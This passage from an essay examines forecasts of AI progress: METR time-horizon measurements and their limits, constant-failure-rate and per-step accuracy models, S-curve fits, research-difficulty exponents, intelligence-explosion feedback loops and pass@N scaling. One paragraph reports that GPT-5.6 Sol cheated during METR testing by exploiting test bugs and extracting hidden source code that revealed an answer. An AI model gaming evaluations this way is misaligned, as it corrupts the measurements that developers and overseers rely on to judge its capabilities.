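In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered 80% horizons generally. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, and the doubling time for horizons since 2023 is now about 129 days.

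A larger limitation is the shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. Humans had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so researchers estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours, and leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the model's estimate to about seven hours. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

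Shorter task lengths have had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which progress in 2025 took place. Replying to a similar criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author said the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars.

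Cheating can make the result almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden source code that revealed an answer. According to Metavert, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

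*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* had not appeared by then.

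### Do models fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. The chance of reaching the end without one is

success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

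Claude Opus 4.5 does worse than this. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. Part of the gap comes from the curve-fitting mistake, which lowered 80% horizons. With the expanded suite and the corrected fit, the prediction is 95 minutes and METR's figure is 49. The five other recent AI models that Metavert lists also fall short, with 80% horizons ranging from 0.10 of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

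These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because METR reads both horizons from a fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves change this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. If both changed in the direction that supports Ord, the ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. Errors in the task lengths probably also make the 80% horizons too low.

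GPT-5's results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, its chance of success on any of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. With six attempts at each, it should have succeeded every time on fewer than 7% of them.

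GPT-5 finds some two-hour tasks easy and can't do others, for reasons that human working time doesn't capture. The constant-failure-rate model is still a useful warning about reliability. A company that needs 99% success can't plan around a 50% horizon, and on METR's curves even the drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is larger than Ord's model predicts.

### How small gains per step make tasks much longer

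Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply similar mathematics to steps instead of minutes. If a task consists of n steps and a model gets each one right with probability a, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability aⁿ. The longest task it can complete at a success rate s is then

n = ln(s) / ln(a)

At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of 69 steps. With 99.5% accuracy it can complete 138 steps, and with 99.9% it can complete 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point from the first model to the last, even though the last can complete tasks ten times as long.

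In general, halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially, even though accuracy on short tests appears to have stopped improving. This is a plausible mechanism for the trend.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks by giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Larger models correctly executed many more turns than smaller ones, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

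The formula applies to tasks that are long because they have many steps of similar difficulty, but it works badly if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose a task has 100 routine steps, each with 99.9% accuracy, and one step that needs an insight the model has only 10% of the time. The model succeeds 9% of the time, and making the routine steps perfect would raise that only to 10%. Much of the dispute about forecasts is about how many valuable tasks contain a step like that.

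### Years of work and hard discoveries

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of government to end a war are difficult in different ways, and there is no obvious common unit for measuring them.

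The essay also objects to METR's choice of tasks. If a designer can specify a problem precisely and check the answer automatically, someone already knows what a solution looks like. For many scientific problems, finding that out is a large part of the work. The essay compares predicting transformative AI from such tasks to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. It allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics, where it is clear what would count as a solution but still very hard to find one.

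A METR author replied in the comments that the original paper had tested how far the results apply to other work, including messier tasks, SWE-bench Verified and METR's own software projects. Another commenter compared the horizon with scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and a language model's test loss. Scaling laws are useful for prediction even though nobody has derived them from a theory of intelligence, so the horizon might also be useful for prediction without one.

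That is a good defence of the trend on tasks like METR's, but it doesn't justify treating Shannon's five years as a time horizon that some model will reach on a date we can calculate. We know how long a discovery takes only after someone has made it, and that time depends on what the discoverer already knew and whether an easier route existed. METR's tasks avoid most of these problems because they are well specified and several people can attempt each one, but this also makes them a poor sample of discoveries.

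### Other fields and messier work

In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter is about ten doublings behind, or a little over three years at four months per doubling.

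METR also found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. Its contractors do the tasks with little context, as a new employee would, and someone who already knows the project can be much faster. A task that METR times at two hours may therefore take an experienced employee far less time. Scoring code by maintainers' stricter rules shortens the horizon further.

Company data suggest how large the difference can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from a capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The highest 80% horizon METR had measured by October was 3.1 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That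 is about 12 times the OpenAI figure, and Naam notes that experts' familiarity with their own field could account for a gap of up to ten times.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, so it fell more gradually with task length in October than in March.

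Fitting the type of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve has just two points and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks in those figures. Still, they show how Naam can find slow growth at 80% in a company whose agents are quickly getting better at long tasks. A forecaster who extends the 50% horizon and assumes the 80% horizon will grow at a similar rate could be badly wrong about reliability, although in METR's own data the two grow at similar rates.

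Whether AI succeeds at a task depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

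### Is the curve already bending?

Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look alike. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

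That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to future progress. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20 minutes is small for a model with a three-hour horizon and enormous for one with a three-minute horizon, but measuring in minutes counts them equally, so the latest models have the most influence on the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits aren't directly comparable, and present the result as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than as a forecast.

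Later models have exceeded the maximum this curve implies. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, here June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, which implies a maximum of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite, though with a very wide confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, about five hours, is well above the maximum. This illustrates METR's reply to proposals for an S-curve, that small changes in early data can produce very different maximums.

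Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which an AI's horizon is the product of its basic ability and the boost it gets from reasoning at length before answering. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They prove that when several such technologies arrive one after another, their product can keep growing roughly exponentially, then level off after the last one matures. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. After that, the reasoning component could at most double.

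A steady trend in past data can't rule out a slowdown, because it might come from a series of breakthroughs that happened to arrive on time. A forecaster who extends the trend has to defend the assumption that when the gains from reasoning run out, something else will replace it as a source of growth, as reasoning replaced larger models. The doubling that METR reported in November 2026 shows that those gains hadn't run out by then.

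### The missing link to compute

A researcher could check whether each doubling is getting harder by comparing horizons with the resources used to reach them. If the horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows tenfold, each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute as the one before. It would support the critics if that factor rose over time.

The public data can't settle this. Costa examined the records of 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19, including every one released in 2026, lacked a compute estimate. Seven systems from a few developers are not enough to show whether the factor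 is changing, and companies that keep their compute secret may differ from those that don't.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, or 73%, came from METR's horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour the kind of work that developers train models to do, all 52 share that bias, and adding more models won't remove it. Other organisations would need to measure the same models over several years with different tasks. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness made the audit possible.

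### Could each doubling be easier than the last?

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, uses METR's horizon to forecast when AI will be able to take over coding from humans. One of the main possibilities in its forecast is that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40.

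The forecasters gave several reasons. People seem to need fewer new skills to move from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects, though the forecasters acknowledged that this might not hold for AI. The trend had also sped up since 2024. And an AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The mathematics of steps suggests that error correction could be another mechanism. An agent that gets better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes needs fewer perfect steps, and if it could repair every mistake, length alone would no longer be an obstacle.

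The problem with the assumption is that it largely fixes the result in advance. The intervals of 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on never add up to more than 40 months, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Whether a model starts with a horizon of one second or one hour, it would pass every finite length within 40 months. The blogger titotal made this objection in 2025 and added that the forecasters had little evidence for the curve. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also becomes infinite at a finite date but has a different shape from the *AI 2027* curve. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year.

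Doublings could also come faster because AI speeds up the research, even if none of them is easier than the last. According to Naam, METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judges that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the faster pace will last only as long as spending keeps growing at its new rate.

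## Which forecasting models include a term for rising difficulty?

A trend line fitted to benchmark scores or time horizons has no separate term for difficulty, because its slope combines rising difficulty with the growing resources that overcame it. Other models include one. Robin Hanson and Ramez Naam each made a simple assumption about difficulty and concluded that AI would advance slowly. Economists represent difficulty with an exponent that they can estimate from the history of research. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that problems get harder, but they disagree about how quickly, and about how much research effort will grow in response.

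### Hanson's even spread of difficulty

Hanson, an economist, has suggested that AI progress comes mainly from better hardware, because researchers can't explore most ideas for better algorithms until computers are fast enough. He expects exponential growth in hardware to produce roughly linear growth in automation. This amounts to assuming that tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of the computing power they need, so that each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same share of tasks.

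Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, at a stable pace, which implies that the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The research project AI Impacts calculated 372 years from his responses.

Mark Xu, in a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, replied by calculating how much computing power this would take. If the price of computation kept falling tenfold every 7.7 years, it would fall by a factor of 10^48 in 372 years. An economy growing 3.5% a year would also have about 10^5 times as much to spend. Starting from the 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, the largest training run would then use about 10^76. Evolution produced human intelligence with at most 10^45 operations, according to Erdil's upper limit, so Xu and Shulman conclude that the extrapolation must be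 wrong.

They think the mistake is assuming that after the first 5% of progress, the remaining 95% will take 19 times as long. A dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion, but only about 24 more to reach $10 billion. Multiplying the 217 years by ten would give a total of about 2,170 years instead of about 241.

The two sides therefore assume very different spreads of difficulty. If each thousandfold increase in computing power covers 5% of the distance, the tasks span 60 factors of ten. If each covers 10%, they span 30. Xu and Shulman instead expect a large share of the tasks to lie close together near the end. They don't give an exact curve. For example, if the share covered starts at 5% and doubles with every thousandfold increase, AI would cover the whole distance in about 13 more factors of ten.

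Their evidence for bunching comes partly from biology. More than 99% of evolutionary history had passed when chimpanzees appeared, and their brains are less than ten times smaller than ours, but few people would say that an AI as capable as a chimpanzee was 90% of the way to human level. Researchers' answers also vary widely. A larger survey in 2016 implied 36 years by the same method, or 142 years counting only respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield. In that survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating.

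The reply is strong against the 372-year figure, but it assumes that computing power is the main obstacle. Calculating how much computing power researchers would have won't persuade someone who thinks they wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with an unlimited amount. Hanson also seems to measure progress more by economic growth than by years, so he might accept the enormous requirement.

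Even on that reading, the date depends on how fast resources grow. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would grow by 53 factors of ten in about 76 years instead of 372. That pace is unlikely to last that long, but a forecaster who accepts Hanson's spread still needs a separate forecast of computing power.

### Naam's shrinking gains

Hanson considers human researchers, while Ramez Naam, a writer and futurist, considers an AI that designs its own successor. In 2014, Naam assumed that designing a more intelligent mind gets harder faster than the designer gets smarter. In the updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could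 manage only a 19% improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking, with their combined effect approaching a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

The factor of improvement in each generation is the square root of the one before:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

If difficulty rises with the cube of intelligence, the total gain in intelligence is only 41%. If the exponent is 1.5, the gain is fourfold. Each generation is twice as intelligent as the last only if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, so Naam concludes that there will be no sudden takeoff unless the relation is linear or very close to it.

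He supports this with two examples. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. That loop has helped keep computing power doubling at regular intervals, but it hasn't made the doublings come faster.

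In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that Naam holds resources fixed, even though an AI that needs more computation for its next improvement could get more computers. Gwern also quotes Naam's original version, in which the successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. This can't be right, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

The ceiling in the updated version disappears even without extra computers, if the AI can keep working. Suppose reaching intelligence N takes N² units of research in total, and an AI of intelligence N does N units a year. Going from 10 to 11 takes 21 units, or about two years. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years because the AI works ten times as fast. Intelligence rises by half a point a year indefinitely. Naam is right that squared difficulty prevents a takeoff here,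 since the percentage gain shrinks every year. But his ceiling comes from assuming that each generation does a limited amount of work before it hands over to the next.

Gwern also argues against the broader idea that computational complexity, meaning how the work a problem requires grows with its size, sets a low limit on what any AI can do. The most discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people often don't need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities can become hopeless as the number of cities grows, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Go is also extremely hard in theory, but programs play it far better than people do.

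A small advantage can also matter more than it seems. By the usual rating formula, the chess program Komodo in 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, the consequences for the planet have been enormous.

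These points refute the claim that complexity theory alone makes very capable AI impossible, but they don't show that AI research has shortcuts of this kind. Naam had also allowed for approximations, noting that the fastest methods in chemistry still scale with the square of the system's size and are the least accurate. Another reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Naam chose his exponent by analogy, and Gwern doesn't offer a measured one.

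### The economists' model of research

Economists estimate the exponent from records of research effort and progress. The usual model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = c × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. For AI, A can be algorithmic efficiency, the same multiplier as in effective compute. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is the term for rising difficulty. If β is 0, a given amount of research always improves the technology by the same percentage, but if β is positive, that percentage falls as the technology advances.

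Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate. For A to grow steadily too, S^λ and A^β have to rise at the same rate, so that their ratio stays constant. This gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If λ/β is 0.5 and research effort grows 10% a year, the technology improves by about 5% a year. If effort stops growing, progress slows. The same balance between growing resources and growing difficulty lets a trend line stay straight.

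The result changes if AI does the research, because better AI then means more research effort. In the simplest case S rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

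| Doubling of A | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | 2 weeks | 12 months | 23 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Research gets harder in all three columns. When β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the AI doing the research has become twice as productive, so the doubling takes less time. When β is 1.5, each doubling takes 2.8 times as much research, so it takes longer even with twice the productivity. Naam's squared difficulty corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, which slows progress even more.

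In the fast column, the intervals add up to only about 41 months however many doublings there are, so A becomes infinite on a fixed date, as the time horizon does in *AI 2027*. The twentieth doubling takes about 12 hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, explicitly models the time needed to go around the feedback loop. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation took at least three months to train and test, growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could improve on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last one did, but A would be finite on every date.

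### What past research shows about β

Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that β is positive. They found an 18-fold increase in the research needed to double chip density, and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time when each improvement takes more work. More people can work in parallel, and shared methods save them from repeating what others have done.

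AI research could accelerate itself if β is less than λ, so a positive β doesn't settle the question. Chip density, for example, doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, while research effort doubled only about four times. Dividing 20 by 4 gives a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though chips are the industry most often used to show that ideas are getting harder to find.

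Chip progress didn't keep accelerating because people still did most of the work at Intel, so research effort (S) didn't rise in proportion to chip density (A). A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly better technology increases research effort, as well as λ and β.

Software estimates have caused some confusion for the same reason. A 2024 survey of estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI covers computer vision, how much experience game-playing and robotic agents need in order to learn, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite the survey as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate without help from AI, which only requires β to be positive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use such estimates to argue that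 doubling research effort usually more than doubles software performance. This means that λ is greater than β, which can be true while β is positive.

The estimates are weak evidence for either claim about advanced AI. The data for computer vision cover only ten years, and those for learning from experience only four. According to the survey, every estimate has serious methodological problems that are very hard to fix. Nobody has a direct count of the research effort that went into a piece of software, so the estimates rely on assumed effort, and any error in that assumption changes λ/β by the same proportion.

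Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same kind of model at Forethought in 2025 to study whether automated AI research would lead to an explosion in software progress. Such a model has to assume how human researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments combine to produce progress. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI systems differ from people and on how much more researchers achieve when they are more intelligent. If experiments are essential and computing power is scarce, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

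### How MacAskill and Moorhouse treat difficulty

MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise growth in research effort much more than growth in difficulty. They estimate that more training compute, more inference compute and better algorithms together increase the cognitive labour AI can supply about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. They conclude that AI labour is growing more than 500 times faster, and that once it rivals human labour, total research effort will grow far faster than before.

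The 500-fold comparison uses percentage growth. The economists' formula uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. On that scale, a 25-fold yearly increase is still about 80 times as fast as a 4% increase. Even with a λ/β of only 0.1, the 25-fold increase would improve technology by about 38% a year, provided that AI labour could replace human labour in all research.

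A cognitive scientist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI and human researchers unfairly. They adjust the number of AI researchers for better computers and algorithms, but not the number of human researchers for the better tools they get each year. The three sources of AI growth also depend on each other. If algorithms stop improving, investors will probably pay for less computing power. The critic adds that the software studies behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of diminishing returns concern narrow problems, while improving an AI researcher requires very general abilities.

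One of the two authors replied that returns don't obviously diminish faster in broad fields than in narrow ones. A program that only plays checkers may run out of improvements sooner than a general system. He put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40%, and said the paper's main argument doesn't depend on it. He also conceded that bottlenecks matter. If a task takes 20% of a researcher's time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the research by at most 25%.

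That reply is reasonable about narrow and broad fields, but it leaves β uncertain. Fast growth in AI labour makes rapid progress more likely at any given β. Whether progress can continue after computing power stops growing depends on the returns to research, which we can't infer from the growth of AI labour.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. They ask whether this could accelerate progress with no growth in human researchers or computing power. In their simplest calibration it can if

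(λ/β) × a × b > 1

Here a is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other factor, b, is the number of index points gained each time algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so λ/β is 1. They estimate b at about 6.5 from the relation between index scores and training compute. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if a is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

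To see how large the gain has been in practice, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with the first version of Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points more. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain, spread over 16 points, is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

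The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table shows what happens to the strength of the loop when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain of 4 times, as in the original calculation | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of 2 times | 0.28 |
| Productivity gain of 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| Gain of 4 times, research effort growing tenfold a year | 0.27 |
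| Gain of 4 times, algorithms improving tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 times are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey published in May 2026. Research effort may well have grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure partly because their estimate for algorithms dates from 2024, before that surge. But they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, which would put the loop just above the threshold.

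The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the researchers expect the gain per point to be increasing. In comments METR (2026) published in a separate note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation supports the view that feedback was probably too weak by mid-2026, but it isn't precise enough to show how long that will remain true.

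Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues’ calibration would give the same result if AI had made researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, so much of the difference could come from how much one trusts reports of larger gains. Naam now expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and warns that he could be underestimating AI as earlier forecasters did.

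*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the evidence on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate their own model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. This is compatible with METR's judgement that AI caused most, perhaps 80%, of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, because a feedback loop too weak to make growth accelerate indefinitely can still speed up progress considerably. If the loop has a strength of 0.56, each percentage point of growth from other sources leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Growth would then settle at a higher rate.

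More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic effects add to the strength of the research loop, so the total could be above 1 even if the research loop alone is below 1. They leave the economic effects out of the calibration for simplicity and because those effects work more slowly.

Computing power could also limit the loop in a way that a single β doesn't capture. If some better algorithms work only in large training runs, inventing them brings little benefit until there is enough compute for those runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic quality. With training compute fixed at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement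 adds nothing.

### What an average leaves out

All of these estimates treat a field as having one level of technology, but AI may improve some parts of its own design much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add together. Suppose each uses half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would look like a self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stop until AI could improve the other process.

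They expect the largest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a model run faster. Checking a better model design takes more. An AI might therefore improve quickly at optimising algorithms without getting much better at vision, judgement or other economically useful work. A β estimated from optimisation would then be too optimistic for AI progress as a whole.

An estimate of β is also little help in predicting the next step, because it describes only the steps researchers have already taken. Suppose two fields have the same β because each has doubled its technology four times, and the doublings took 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of research. The next doubling might take 16 units in the first field, where the pattern continues, and 1,000 in the second, where the easy ideas have run out. A forecaster with only the past data would make the same prediction for both.

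Researchers trying to improve a technology can usually work around a problem that turns out to be too hard. If chip designers can't shrink one component, they can change another and still increase density. The failed attempt adds to total research effort, but β doesn't measure how much more work that problem would have taken. Someone who wants a proof of a particular conjecture can't switch to an easier one. To predict whether AI will find that proof, a forecaster needs to know how success and the effort required vary between problems, and β gives only an average over the whole field.

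## How much more compute does a given model need for a harder mathematical problem?

Researchers can measure how much the compute a model needs varies between problems by keeping the model fixed and letting it try each problem many times. A model's pass@N is the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. Mathematics suits this experiment because an answer key or a proof checker can easily identify the correct attempts.

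### How pass@N grows with the number of attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and pass@N is the average of this over all the problems. When p is 1/1,000, the chance of success is about 1% after 10 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. As a rough rule, N attempts solve most of the problems with a success rate above 1/N and few of those with a rate far below it.

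Suppose a benchmark has as many problems with success rates between 1/10 and 1/100 as between 1/100 and 1/1,000, and so on down. Each tenfold increase in attempts, such as from 100 to 1,000, then lets the model solve another group of the same size. This growth is log-linear, meaning that pass@N is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis for attempts.

The line stays straight only while there are more groups to reach. On benchmark A in the table, success rates are spread evenly over six powers of ten, from 1 down to one in a million. On benchmark B, half of the problems have success rates spread evenly over three powers of ten, from 1 down to one in a thousand, and the model can never solve the other half.

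| Attempts | pass@N on A | pass@N on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | 38% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 87% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 50% |

After 100 attempts, the two benchmarks still look almost the same. A forecaster who extended the trend line would be about right for A and far too optimistic for B.

### Problems that take several steps

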